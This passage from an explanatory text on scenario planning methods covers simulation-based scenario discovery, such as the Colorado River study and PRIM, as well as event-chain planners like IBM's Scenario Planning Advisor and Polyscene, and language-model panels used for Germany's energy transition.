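The best-known large application concerns the Colorado River. The U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water supplies in the American West, studied with seven states how supply and demand might get out of balance over the following 50 years. According to Lempert, the analysts ran the Bureau's river model along 24,000 alternative paths. The paths combined 1,000 climate projections with several projections of demand and different assumptions about how future decision makers would behave in a crisis. Some climate projections came from recent records, others from evidence of the river's ancient flows or from climate models. The river model produced 26 performance measures covering water supply, energy, the environment, recreation and the economy.

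Whether the current management plan worked or failed on a given path depended mostly on two drivers, the river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight-year period. Differences in demand and the other uncertainties mattered less. The analysts used these two drivers to map four scenarios: one in which business as usual was good enough, two that called for adaptive plans, and one, labelled "transformative", in which the adaptive plans also failed.

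An adaptive plan combines early actions with trends to watch and further steps to take if those trends worsen. For example, to prepare the lower part of the basin for flows below the historical average, planners would need no new measures by 2020, measures yielding 1.9 million acre-feet of water by 2030 (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), and 3.9 million by 2060. This schedule would meet the delivery targets in 90% of futures. Planners could follow it until 2040, then switch to a more demanding one if river flows, reservoir levels or climate forecasts had worsened.

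The two-driver map resembles a workshop's two-by-two grid, but the analysts found its axes by testing the plan. A practical drawback is that planners can't know the fifty-year average flow until the fifty years are over, so they have to judge from early signs which scenario they are in.

### Starting without a good model

The Bureau already had a river model that its partners were used to, but many planners have nothing like it. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007) tested ways of generating very large numbers of scenarios in both situations. The researchers judged each method on whether it could work without a good initial model, how many dimensions of the future it considered, how thoroughly it explored them, and how good the resulting knowledge was.

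One experiment began with a reasonable but untested model, and the other with only a list of conditions that might distinguish one future from another, compiled from one analyst's thinking and a group brainstorming session. To interpret the results, the researchers tried simple sensitivity analysis, data-mining filters and "motivated metamodeling", in which the analyst fits a simpler model to the results and uses knowledge of the subject to choose its form. They concluded that the technique could widen planners' sense of what is possible and show how unfamiliar developments might come about, but that it needed much more work. The researchers had developed the method themselves, and they described these demonstrations as preliminary.

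A list of conditions has no equations, so a computer can combine its items but cannot work out what they lead to. Lempert suggests using simple models, including ones drawn from experts' judgements, for parts of a system that nobody has modelled in detail. A fuzzy cognitive map is one of the simplest. It is a diagram of factors joined by arrows. Each factor has a value between −1 and 1, where 0 means no change from today, and each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1 for how strongly one factor raises or lowers another. The computer updates all the factors together, one step at a time:

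*xⱼ*(*t* + 1) = *f*( Σ *wᵢⱼ* *xᵢ*(*t*) ), summed over every factor *i* with an arrow to *j*

Here *xᵢ*(*t*) is the value of factor *i* at step *t*, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the arrow from *i* to *j*. The function *f*, often the hyperbolic tangent, keeps the result between −1 and 1. Some versions also add the factor's own previous value to the sum.

Suppose the port's planners draw four arrows. Tariffs reduce traffic (−0.6), traffic raises revenue (+0.8), revenue raises investment (+0.7) and investment attracts traffic (+0.5). They hold tariffs at 1 and start everything else at 0. Traffic drops to −0.54 at the first step. Revenue falls to −0.41 at the second and investment to −0.28 at the third. The fall in investment then reduces traffic further, to −0.63 at the fourth step. The map eventually settles with traffic at −0.64, revenue at −0.47 and investment at −0.32.

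The loop makes the damage worse than the tariffs alone would. The map's values show only the direction and rough strength of each change, so −0.64 can't be converted into a number of containers, and the map's steps don't correspond to years. The planners can treat the weights as uncertainties, run the map with 1,000 different sets of them and apply PRIM to the bad outcomes. A cross-impact balance can't be used this way because it only tests whether a combination of states is consistent, while the map calculates how strongly each factor responds.

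Software can draft the diagram from documents. Davis and colleagues describe a pipeline they built for this in 2022. It puts a series of questions to a collection of texts, much as a facilitator would question an expert, and uses a language model to extract concepts and the links between them. People choose the sources, specify the filters and set the confidence level below which the program discards a link. The output is a graph, and planners would still have to check the direction of each arrow and give it a weight before running the graph as a fuzzy cognitive map. They would also need to know which documents the graph came from. Of the eleven text-mining studies that Davis and colleagues reviewed, four relied on news feeds, and none of those four fully disclosed its sources.

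### Sorting whole trajectories

Classifying each run only as a success or a failure leaves out most of what happened in it. Two terminals may both miss their target after 15 years, one because it never filled up and the other because it boomed and then lost its customers. Planners would want to prepare for these two cases differently.

Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, group runs by how their results change over the whole simulation. They built a model of a fictional protest movement for police and security planners and ran it 1,000 times, varying 20 inputs. For each run they recorded the number of protests and the number of experienced protesters over time. An algorithm then grouped runs with similar curves, even if the rises and falls came at slightly different times.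 The researchers set the number of groups to five, then used PRIM to find a box of input ranges and wrote a short narrative for each group.

| Scenario | Course of the movement | Runs | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | Surges, almost dies out, then returns | 314 | 67% | 82% |
| Hidden Threat | Few protests, but a large, loyal core | 82 | 61% | 76% |
| Intensity | Constantly active, with sharp swings | 70 | 51% | 27% |
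| Indifference | Never gathers momentum | 183 | 30% | 81% |
| Flickering | Repeatedly gains and loses support at a low level | 351 | 56% | 81% |

These patterns are much more like stories than a list of failed runs would be, and none is simply the best or worst case. If the police counted only protests, they would struggle to tell Hidden Threat from a movement in decline. Four of the five boxes predict their pattern fairly well. When Steinmann and colleagues ran new simulations from inside the boxes, the curves looked similar to the originals. The box for Intensity predicts poorly because almost three-quarters of the runs inside it belong to other groups.

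Another 321 runs lie in no box. They follow the same five patterns, but they come from border regions where similar inputs lead to different patterns. A planner who reads only the five narratives won't learn that the inputs for about a third of the runs don't point clearly to any one of them. Steinmann and colleagues also found little guidance on how to write a narrative from a model's output, and they don't know how a narrative's length or style might affect the decisions people make with it.

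### Are boxes the right shape?

The conditions in which a plan fails do not always form a box. High interest rates might be harmless when trade is growing quickly but ruinous when trade is growing slowly, so the boundary between success and failure runs diagonally across the two drivers. A box can only approximate a diagonal boundary. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to PRIM, but they tested them on different problems, so the results are hard to compare.

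ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, offer a common test. In place of a simulation, they use geometric shapes whose true boundaries they know. They can blur the edges to imitate a messy model and add up to 30 dimensions, most of them irrelevant. To demonstrate the workflow, they compared three algorithms on two flat shapes, a tilted rectangle and a barbell, with 10,000 points each. CART, the main established rival to PRIM, builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the points in two at a value of one driver. HHCART(D) is a version that can also split them diagonally. The table gives coverage first and then density.

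| Shape | PRIM | CART | HHCART(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | 1 box: 79%, 80% | 3 boxes: 70%, 86% | 2 regions: 80%, 84% |
| Barbell | 2 boxes: 68%, 93% | 4 boxes: 77%, 90% | 1 region: 88%, 79% |

ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM still appears to be the algorithm of choice. The scores alone don't settle it, since HHCART(D) beats PRIM slightly on both measures for the rectangle. Their reason is that people have to understand the result. A diagonal split might produce a rule such as 0.6 × GDP growth − 0.4 × fuel price + 1.2 × investment risk ≤ 2.5, which nobody could turn into a pen-picture. PRIM also lets the analyst choose from a series of boxes, whereas CART gives a single answer.

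That preference is reasonable, but it depends on how one measures ease of understanding, and ter Horst and colleagues admit that there is no agreed measure. Researchers count the drivers or the boxes instead. The paper quotes a rule of thumb of at most three or four boxes, each with limits on two or three drivers. Even a simple box can be hard to explain if its drivers are technical. For example, "steepness of disturbance" helps define all five protest scenarios, but a police chief would need the term explained.

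### What the model leaves out

The most serious objection is that the results depend entirely on the model. If its equations are wrong, all 24,000 runs repeat the mistake. Bankes warned that analysts tend to model in detail whatever is easy to model and ignore the rest, which biases the results. A large number of runs can then make a poorly understood problem look settled.

Bankes answers that the result of a study is the argument it supports, and that the model's output is only part of the evidence. Some arguments can hold even when the model is poor. If the terminal loses money even when every doubtful assumption favours it, the port has a good reason not to build, whether or not the traffic equations are accurate. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) therefore concludes that reviewers should check the research strategy instead of the model, including which set of models the analysts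 considered and how they sampled from it.

Using several models can also show how much the results depend on the choice of model. In a study of biodiversity in California that Lempert describes, most of the variation in the results came from the 48 models of how species respond to climate, and less came from the climate projections. An analyst with only one species model would have missed the largest source of uncertainty. A plan that includes responses to bad news also relies less on the model being accurate. When someone at a public meeting asked the planning director of Southern California's main water supplier whether he trusted the climate models, he said not necessarily, but he did trust the agency's contingency plans.

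These are good answers to the objection that the model has to be right, but they are weaker against surprises that nobody included in the model. If Shell had simulated its plans in 1971 with a model that assumed oil producers would pump as much as the world demanded, no run would have shown a shortage, however widely the analysts varied demand. Wack's team saw the danger because they asked what the producers wanted.

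Bankes replies that even simple models can surprise their builders by showing that harmless-looking assumptions have unexpected consequences, as the tariff loop does on a small scale. But these surprises follow from what is already in the model, and an event the modeller left out cannot appear in any run. Repeated testing can at least prompt people to ask what else might break the plan. The river model showed that the adaptive plans for the Colorado failed in the driest futures, which led Lempert to propose adding economic models so that analysts could test more drastic remedies, such as wider use of markets to reallocate water.

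## Searching for chains of events that lead to different futures

A simulation can show that the port's terminal fails when trade is slow and a rival opens early, but in *The Rival Quay*, the writer had to invent the reason for the slow trade. Planners who follow Kahn consider that explanation the scenario itself, so for them software should search for it.

One argument for this view is that it helps managers decide what to do about a scenario. According to IBM Research, they can encourage a possible future event, prevent it, or repair the damage if prevention fails. To encourage or prevent an event, they need to know what comes before it and who could change it. If a tariff war would cause slow trade, the port could lobby the government or seek customers in unaffected countries, but neither would help much if the cause were a recession. A sequence also gives planners early signs to watch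 for, which a list of end states does not. The Colorado River planners had to use such signs to judge which future they were in.

Event chains can also include things that have never happened. Unlike a statistical forecast, a chain can be built without past cases, as long as there is a reason for each step. People can often judge the steps even when the whole sequence would be new.

### How automated planning works

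Automated planning is a branch of AI that finds sequences of actions, for example to tell a robot how to fetch a parcel. The programmer lists the facts that hold at the start and the actions that are available. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The program then searches for a sequence that reaches a goal, usually the one that uses the least time or other resources. To build scenarios, researchers define actions that governments, companies and rivals could take, and have the program find many sequences instead of the best one.

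Suppose the port begins with a trade dispute, no tariffs, plenty of long-distance trade and no new terminal. Its planners write down five events.

| Event | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The government imposes tariffs | A trade dispute | Tariffs are in force |
| Manufacturers move their suppliers closer | Tariffs in force | Long-distance trade falls |
| The governments settle | A trade dispute | The dispute and any tariffs end |
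| The port opens its terminal | No new terminal yet | The terminal is open |
| The port cuts its fees | An open terminal and little long-distance trade | Fees fall |

Only the tariffs, the settlement and the opening can happen first. Each changes the facts that determine what can happen next, so the possible futures branch like a tree. The shortest route to a fee cut takes four events, and the preconditions allow only three of their 24 orderings. The tariffs have to come before the suppliers move, and the terminal can open at any point before the fee cut, which comes last.

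The order of events can also change the outcome. If the governments settle before the manufacturers move, the port keeps its trade. If they settle afterwards, the tariffs end but the suppliers stay where they are, because no event on the list brings them back. The result is free trade, little traffic and an expensive new terminal. A planner who looked only at this end state might reject it as contradictory, because it makes sense only as the result of that sequence. This is the best argument for searching for chains of events instead of checking combinations.

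### IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor

The largest known attempt to put this into practice is IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, which the company first used in 2016 and 2017 to study its own business risks. *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Sohrabi, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes it most fully. Risk experts draw mind maps, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to consequences. Each map centres on one development, such as a currency losing value against the dollar. Some arrows end at a consequence for IBM, and others lead to the centre of another map, so the program can follow a chain across several maps. One chain runs from high inflation to a weaker currency, more competitive exports, a fall in commodity prices, lower profits for local businesses and finally less client spending on IBM's products.

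The experts then rate how likely each link is and how much it would matter as low, medium or high by answering automatically generated questions. The program converts these ratings into costs, with lower costs for higher-rated links. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea give sample values in *Planning-based Scenario Generation for Enterprise Risk Management*: 15 to start a chain at a medium level, 10 for each medium link and 6 for the last step to a business consequence. With these values, the inflation chain has a total cost of 15 + 4 × 10 + 6 = 61.

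Users choose news developments that they want the scenarios to take into account. The program may leave one out of a chain, but the penalty is five times that for a medium link. With the sample values, it would therefore add four medium links (a total penalty of 40) rather than leave out one development (a penalty of 50).

The program generates about a thousand low-cost chains, keeps those with the lowest cost, and groups similar ones together. Users see three to six groups, each presented as a scenario with a diagram of its chains, a list of business consequences, and leading indicators. Managers can watch for these indicators, which are events that occur early in that group's chains but not in the others.

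The method's results can be misread in two ways. A chain's cost combines likelihood with impact, so it can't be read as a probability. A chain can have a low cost because it is likely or because it would matter a great deal. The earlier version of the program also labelled a development "probable" if it appeared at the end of more than 66% of the chains in a group, and "possible" if it appeared at the end of 25 to 66%. Those percentages are shares of the chains that the program kept. They depend on how the experts drew the maps, and a consequence that many arrows lead to will look more probable than one with a single strong cause.

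Seven teams at IBM tried the system. One risk expert and an assistant had spent three months drawing the 23 mind maps, which contained about 670 links. The teams found the program easy to use and reported that about 80% of its scenarios identified consequences that affected their business directly or indirectly. Teams exposed to frequent political or economic change found it more useful than those in stable conditions. Several teams asked for confidence levels or at least a ranking, though scenario planners disagree about whether to provide these. Sohrabi and colleagues did not collect detailed feedback on each scenario, and they had no baseline for comparison because the teams had not done scenario planning before.

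IBM then rebuilt the system to avoid the three months of drawing. *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that uses a language model to find answers to questions such as "What causes inflation?" in reports, articles and book chapters. It then drafts a map for people to correct. By September 2020, more than 70 IBM finance teams had access to the system, and users inside and outside the company had created 75 new models.

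An outside client tested the rebuilt version on companies' annual reports. In four hours the program processed 293 documents and found 1,775 causal links, while experts processed 22 and found 34. The client estimated that the system could produce a model and ten scenarios in about 11 hours, compared with 3,800 hours for people. This is good evidence that the program is fast, but it doesn't show that the extra links are correct or that the scenarios are as good as the experts' own. Feblowitz and colleagues wanted users to accept 90% of what the program generated, but they don't report whether users did. A later talk by Mareels and Wail, hosted by Australia's air force, describes almost a decade of use in risk management but gives no results.

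### Five standards as rules

IBM's program finds chains of events that it rates as likely and groups them, but it doesn't test whether each chain qualifies as a scenario. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that ranking chains by likelihood favors familiar futures. Their program, Polyscene, which they described in October 2026, turns the five standards for scenarios into rules and rejects any story that breaks one, without ranking the stories.

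| Standard | Polyscene's rule |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Each event is possible when it happens, each actor has a reason to act, and the events are connected |
| Consistent | No situation along the way contains a combination that the analyst has ruled out |
| Relevant | Something the organisation cares about ends up different from how it began |
| Challenging | At least one driver ends in a state the organisation did not expect |
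| Differentiated | No two stories in the set end with the same combination of driver states |

The rule for plausibility is the most complex, and much of it comes from research on programs that write stories. An actor has a reason to act if the action furthers its aims, responds to something another actor did to it, or makes possible a later action that does either. After the first action, everything an actor does must also follow from, respond to or reverse an earlier event. Events with no actor, such as an accident or the outbreak of a war, must make a later action possible, so a disaster that nobody responds to cannot appear. An actor also cannot act in a situation that has already occurred in the same story, which prevents the plot from repeating itself.

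The consistency rule is looser than the test in cross-impact balances. It applies at every step, but it forbids only the combinations the analyst has listed. It would therefore allow heavy trade between hostile powers, as in Europe before 1914, unless the analyst had ruled it out, and the story could pass through that situation on the way to war.

The analyst gives the program a budget rather than a goal to reach. Each event uses one unit, so a budget of five allows at most five events. The program then looks for every combination of driver states that a story can reach within the budget and returns one story for each. The budget only limits length, so a two-event story has no priority over a five-event one. Every story that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so raising the budget can add outcomes but never remove them.

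### Fourteen stories about Shell

Abdelwahed and colleagues explain the rules with a small model of the oil crisis. The actors and events are their own simplification of what happened in 1973. Shell's actual scenarios were not about war.

The model begins in 1972 with a united oil cartel, a region at peace and an oil importer that has a normal capacity to withstand economic harm. Five things can happen:

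- War breaks out between the importer's ally and a hostile neighbour.
- The importer resupplies its ally, if there is a war.
- The cartel imposes an embargo, if the importer has resupplied its ally. This lowers the importer's capacity.
- The cartel splits.
- The importer's economy grows, if the cartel has split. This raises the importer's capacity.

The two drivers are whether the cartel is united and whether the region is at war. Shell expects a united cartel and peace, and it cares about the importer's capacity. With a budget of three, the preconditions allow 14 stories, including one in which nothing happens.

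| Stories | Result |
|---|---|
| No events | Rejected: nothing has changed |
| War | Rejected: the war leads to no action |
| Split | Rejected: the split leads to no action |
| War, split; or split, war | Rejected: neither event leads to an action |
| War, resupply | Rejected: the importer's capacity stays normal |
| War, resupply, split; war, split, resupply; or split, war, resupply | Rejected: the split leads to no action |
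| War, split, growth; split, war, growth; or split, growth, war | Rejected: the war leads to no action |
| War, resupply, embargo | **Kept:** a united cartel in a region at war |
| Split, growth | **Kept:** a divided cartel in a region at peace |

A budget of four allows a third outcome, in which the cartel is divided and the region is at war. In that story, the war leads to the resupply and the split leads to the growth. The war and the split can happen in either order, but the program returns only one version because both orders lead to the same outcome.

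With four events, a contradiction is also possible. The cartel could impose its embargo and then split, which would leave a divided cartel enforcing a joint embargo. A precondition doesn't prevent this, because the cartel is united until it splits. The consistency rule rejects the story because the analyst has ruled out an embargo by a divided cartel in any situation.

In this example, the analyst provides much of the answer by including an embargo as a possible event and giving the cartel a wish to impose one. Without that wish, the program would have rejected the embargo story as unmotivated. Polyscene could have helped Wack's team trace the consequences of what the oil producers wanted, but only after the team had worked out what they wanted.

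The rule that events must lead to other events is also debatable. It excludes stories in which a war and an economic boom happen independently, but unrelated events often occur at the same time, and an organisation has to deal with all of them.

### Six countries from 2021

In a larger test, Abdelwahed and colleagues gave the program the situation on 1 January 2021 and compared its stories with what happened over the next five years. The model covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs. Each pair can be at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations. The model's 65 types of event, from public statements to military attacks, come from a standard scheme for classifying news about relations between states.

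A script set each pair's starting relationship from a database of the previous week's news, mostly by how hostile the reported events were. No pair began at war. Three were hostile (Iran with Israel, Ukraine and the United States) and four were tense (Russia with the same three countries, and China with the United States). A hostile pair goes to war only if one side masses its forces and then strikes, and in a tense pair a threat must come before those two steps. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight outcomes.

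| Wars at the end | The program's story | Wars that took place by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Israel masses forces and strikes Iran | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–US | Iran masses forces and strikes the US | Iran–US |
| Iran–Ukraine | Iran masses forces and strikes Ukraine, then masses forces against the US | None |
| Russia–US | Russia imposes sanctions; the US asks Iran for support; Russia threatens the US, which masses forces and strikes | None |
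| Russia–Ukraine | Russia makes demands; Ukraine asks Iran for support and threatens Russia, which masses forces and attacks | Russia–Ukraine |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–US | Iran masses forces and strikes Ukraine; Iran and the US mass forces against each other; the US strikes | Iran–US |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–US | Iran masses forces and strikes Israel; Iran and the US mass forces against each other; the US strikes | Both |
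| Iran–US and Russia–US | Russia threatens the US, which masses forces against Russia and Iran and strikes both | Iran–US |

Five pairs of countries go to war in at least one story. Three of those pairs actually fought: Russia and Ukraine from February 2022, Iran and Israel in 2024 and 2025, and Iran and the United States in June 2025. The ten pairs that the program left at peace did not fight.

The number of outcomes grows slowly as more events are allowed, from 5 with four events to 8 with five, 9 with six and 11 with seven. The fifth event adds the three combinations of two wars, but no new pair of countries at war. In June 2025 the war between Russia and Ukraine overlapped with the one between Iran and the United States. The program needs more than five events, but no more than seven, to reach that combination. A planner who stopped at five would have seen each war separately, but not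 that they could happen together.

The search deserves only modest credit for including all three wars in its five pairs. Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three only about 2% of the time (10 chances in 455). But the seven pairs that began as tense or hostile already included all three wars, and that list came from a week of news before the search began. The search narrowed the seven pairs to five by dropping Russia–Israel and China–US. Dropping two of the seven at random would have kept all three wars 29% of the time.

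Hindsight is a bigger problem. Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the six countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, so they already knew which countries had fought. They took the starting facts from sources published before 2021 and used events from 2020 to set the thresholds for the news data, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test, and it should carry no more weight than that. A convincing test would require publishing the rules and the stories before the events, then comparing the stories with what happens.

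The stories match actual events less well than their outcomes do. In the story that ends with a war only between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites before Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. The story about Russia and Ukraine correctly has Russia massing forces before it attacks, but it also has Ukraine asking Iran for support, although Iran is hostile to Ukraine in the model's starting facts. That story also includes unnecessary events, since the program can reach the same war in four. Polyscene returns the first story it finds for each outcome, and its rules don't make it prefer a natural one. This is a serious weakness because the method's main attraction is that it explains how a future comes about.

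### Four shipping routes

Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the program to manufacturers and refiners that depend on the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore or the Strait of Hormuz. This model has 17 types of event, including blockages, attacks on ships, low water, rerouting and late deliveries. The drivers are whether the route is closed, whether shipping lines have diverted, and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line. The starting date was again 1 January 2021. With a budget of five, the program found three outcomes for each route.

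For Suez, the set includes the situation of March 2021, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal and some ships went around Africa. The researchers don't count this as a success because they used the same event to set the model's thresholds. They do count the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. In the program's story, the canal is blocked and later cleared, but the real cause was attacks on ships. The model includes attacks as a possible event, but Polyscene shows only one route to each outcome. An analyst reading the set would therefore have learned that shipping lines might divert, but not that attacks might be the reason. The reason matters because a company could respond quite differently to a week-long blockage than to a two-year threat.

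The Suez set also missed plant stoppages, the consequence that mattered most to manufacturers. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts or materials were late. In the model, a manufacturer stops a line only after six events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock. The researchers suggest that a larger event budget could reach a stoppage, but Suez still had three outcomes at seven events. An event budget cuts off long chains of small steps, even when each step is likely to follow from the one before.

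The program put the main events in the right order for Baltimore, where a ship struck the Key Bridge in March 2024. The port closed, and shipping lines went elsewhere. But the program also included a surge in demand, an inflated order and a surcharge, none of which the researchers could find in the record.

None of the three outcomes for Hormuz happened by the end of the test period on 1 January 2026. Less than two months later, American and Israeli strikes began a war with Iran that largely stopped shipping through the strait, according to Reuters' *Strait of Hormuz transit will take ‘weeks’ to resume, largest tanker operator* (2026). The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, but Tan (2026) counted only a dozen commodity vessels in visible traffic over one September weekend in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*.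 A refiner that had prepared in 2021 for a closed strait would have benefited in 2026, although a test ending on 1 January would have counted the scenario as a miss. Counting hits by a deadline is a poor way to judge scenarios, including those for the three wars that did happen.

The Panama case shows that Polyscene cannot find events missing from its model, whatever its budget. Drought reduced traffic through the canal from the middle of 2023, and in January 2024 the shipping company Maersk began moving one service's cargo across Panama by train. The program found that shipping lines might divert, but only around the tip of South America, because its model contained no railway. A language model might have included the train, though the stories it generates are often incoherent. Anyone who knew Panama could have mentioned the train in a workshop. Polyscene can find this option only after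 someone adds it to the model as an event with its own preconditions and effects.

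## Letting language models write scenarios and play the experts

A planner who uses a language model doesn't have to list the Panama railway in advance, because the model's training text probably includes descriptions of it. Earlier software had no such store of knowledge. Lewis (1994), in *The Use of the SaGa Tool for Scenario-Based Planning*, described a program that produced scenarios as prose. SaGa linked numbers and pieces of text through chains of formulas or decision tables. A manager changed the inputs and received a written account of the consequences. For the port, a decision table might pair closed trade and expensive fuel with a sentence about small coastal ships. Lewis thought the tool would suit managers who prefer words to figures. But someone had to build the formulas and tables first, and its scenarios could not include anything missing from them.

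Scenario planners began trying ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022. Spaniol and Rowland (2023) found in *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* that it could produce any number of scenarios on almost any topic at practically no cost. They thought the scenarios' value depended on the user's skill in drawing out good raw material, and they did not expect ChatGPT to replace scenario writers.

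The strongest argument for using language models is that they need less preparation than the other methods. A cross-impact matrix for fifteen drivers needs 1,890 scores, a robustness test needs a simulation model, and a search for event chains needs a list of events with their preconditions. A language model can start with a folder of reports and a description of the organisation. It can read far more than a team could and draft a pen-picture in minutes. The port could redo its scenarios in the week a new tariff comes in. A charity or small town that could never pay for a foresight team could have a first set of scenarios by the end of the day. Ross and Ross make this argument for poorer countries, where simulated experts could support analyses that previously had no expert input.

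Most of the 167 practitioners surveyed for the OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* already use AI to scan for signs of change, analyse data or support scenario development. Governments are trying it too. *Human Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, describes an Australian state government's pilot project. In the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), only 4% of practitioners name accessibility for non-experts as the main benefit, compared with 10% for scenario development. But these respondents already have the expertise, so they may not be the best judges of how useful the tools are to people without it.

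### From reports to pen-pictures

A careful drafting procedure has six steps. The port's planners would first gather sources, such as trade statistics, shipping news and neighbouring ports' published plans. They would then ask the model to list the uncertain factors in these sources, quote a supporting passage for each, and group the factors that overlap. Tariffs, export controls and customs disputes might become a single driver, trade. The planners would decide which drivers to keep and give each one two or three states.

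Next, they ask for one pen-picture at a time and specify the states it must contain, so that the model doesn't decide how the stories differ. In the fifth step, a person or a second model looks for contradictions, unsupported facts and missing causes, and the first model revises the draft. Finally, the planners ask questions about the result, such as what the harbour director in *Home Waters* would regret having built, or which early sign would distinguish that future from *Idle Cranes*.

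The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* documents a quicker version. Two staff members each had a strategy meeting coming up and, as they put it, "minutes, not weeks" to prepare. They spent about half of that time without AI, defining the purpose of the exercise and listing the people and factors that mattered. Then they used seven prompts, correcting each answer before moving on:

1. Study a description of the organisation, the players it deals with and the wider factors that affect it.
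2. List the most important objectives for its strategy.
3. List changes among those players that could disrupt the objectives.
4. List the most surprising and influential political, economic, technological, social or environmental changes that could do the same.
5. Combine these into four contrasting stories with catchy names.
6. Write two questions that each story raises for the organisation today.
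7. Put the stories in a table, with the opportunities, threats and changes in activity that each would bring.

This saves time by skipping the choice of states, but it leaves the model to decide what makes the four stories "contrasting". The OECD's staff call the result "fast-food foresight" and consider it adequate for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but not for official publications without thorough review. They wrote their guide for experienced futurists and warn that others risk "getting bogged down in nonsense". That warning weakens the claim that a small organisation can manage without expertise.

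Another tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, is meant for beginners. A group writes a hypothesis about the future and picks up to four trends from a deck of 80 printed cards. The program adds the cards' text to its prompt, and the model returns a story and the main challenges it raises. In six workshops, 222 people produced 198 scenarios this way. Some participants found the stories too optimistic about technology, so the designers added settings for location and optimism, with mixed results. The tool extrapolates from known trends, so a rare shock appears only if the group writes one into its hypothesis.

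### A panel of simulated experts

In Ross and Ross's study of Germany's energy transition, the language model instead supplies the judgements for the cross-impact analysis, and an algorithm generates the scenarios. They used one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

The model plays five experts, who cover policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. The instructions require each expert to take a position and give reasons, and discourage early agreement. Every discussion must still end in one agreed answer with a short justification. The model works through the items one at a time or in small batches, because the whole workshop would be too long for it to process at once.

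The simulated panel first settled the scope, then chose 15 drivers and defined three states for each, which gives 14,348,907 combinations. The drivers included policy strictness, public acceptance and the role of hydrogen. The panel then filled in the whole matrix and rated its confidence in each score. Last, it chose the starting states for 2025 and a few special rules. Under one rule, fast permitting strengthens the electricity grid more when public acceptance is high.

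The algorithm then ran its 10,000 simulations in five-year steps, with two kinds of random shock on top of the variation in the scores. Structural shocks change the matrix itself, to test whether a scenario survives if the experts misjudged some influences. Dynamic shocks leave the matrix alone and change the score of a particular state during succession. Part of each dynamic shock carries over to the next period:

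η(*t*) = ρ η(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t*)

Here η(*t*) is the shock in period *t*, ρ is the share that persists into the next period and *u*(*t*) is a new random disturbance. If ρ were 0.5, a shock that added 2 points in 2030 would still add 1 point in 2035, before any new disturbance. The shocks can switch a driver from one state to another when the two have similar scores. A few drivers, including public acceptance and policy strictness, change between periods according to probabilities that the panel set.

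Each simulation produces one pathway, a sequence of scenarios from 2025 to 2050. A second simulated panel then chooses among them. Its ten members represent groups such as industry, households, labour unions and environmental interests. They reject pathways with implausible jumps, narrow the rest to four, and agree on a score from 1 to 5 for each pathway on criteria such as feasibility, ambition and equity. Each member also decides how much weight to give each criterion. The value of pathway *p* is the average of the members' weighted totals:

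*V*(*p*) = (1/*R*) Σ *w*(*r*, *c*) *s*(*p*, *c*), summed over every member *r* and criterion *c*

where *R* is the number of members, *w*(*r*, *c*) is the weight that member *r* gives to criterion *c*, and *s*(*p*, *c*) is the pathway's score. Suppose a pathway scores 4 for feasibility and 2 for ambition. A member who weights these 0.7 and 0.3 values it at 3.4, one who weights them 0.4 and 0.6 values it at 2.8, and the average is 3.1. The panel discusses the resulting ranking before it settles on a pathway. Three more simulated experts then turn the chosen pathway into figures for energy models, such as emissions and carbon prices.

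### What the panel chose for Germany

The share of pathways aligned with net-zero emissions grew towards 2050, and the panel chose one of these. In it, Germany starts with medium emissions and becomes aligned with net zero, while hydrogen plays a limited role throughout. Policy strictness stays at medium until 2045, when it and the carbon price both rise. Public acceptance is high from 2030 but returns to medium at the end.

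The choice of a net-zero pathway is not much of a finding, because the panel had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050 and to justify any exception. The story's turning point, a tightening of policy in 2045, comes from a random draw, so a minister reading the scenario would not learn what might cause it. The dates are also hard to reconcile. The written summary describes a decisive shift in 2035, but in the account of the figures, emissions stay flat through 2040 and fall sharply after policy tightens in 2045.

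Anyone can look for such problems because Ross and Ross published the full transcripts, a record few human workshops leave. The transcripts exceed 250,000 words and would take about 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute, but a planner who doubts one score can go straight to the discussion of it. The planner still has to check whether the reasons given with the score are true.

Ross and Ross list several limits of their method. Causal language in the narrative is only an interpretation. Because each driver has just three states, figures such as the carbon price can stay flat for years and then jump. The panel doesn't check that related quantities add up, for example that energy demand by sector sums to total demand. Like other cross-impact analyses, the method can't properly represent a collapse of the system itself. Ross and Ross recommend that people review or override the results at selected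 stages, especially if the scenarios will inform decisions.

### Invented facts

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, an error known as hallucination. According to the World Economic Forum, many practitioners in the 2025 survey worried about this. They also doubted that a model drawing on existing knowledge could look ahead as foresight requires.

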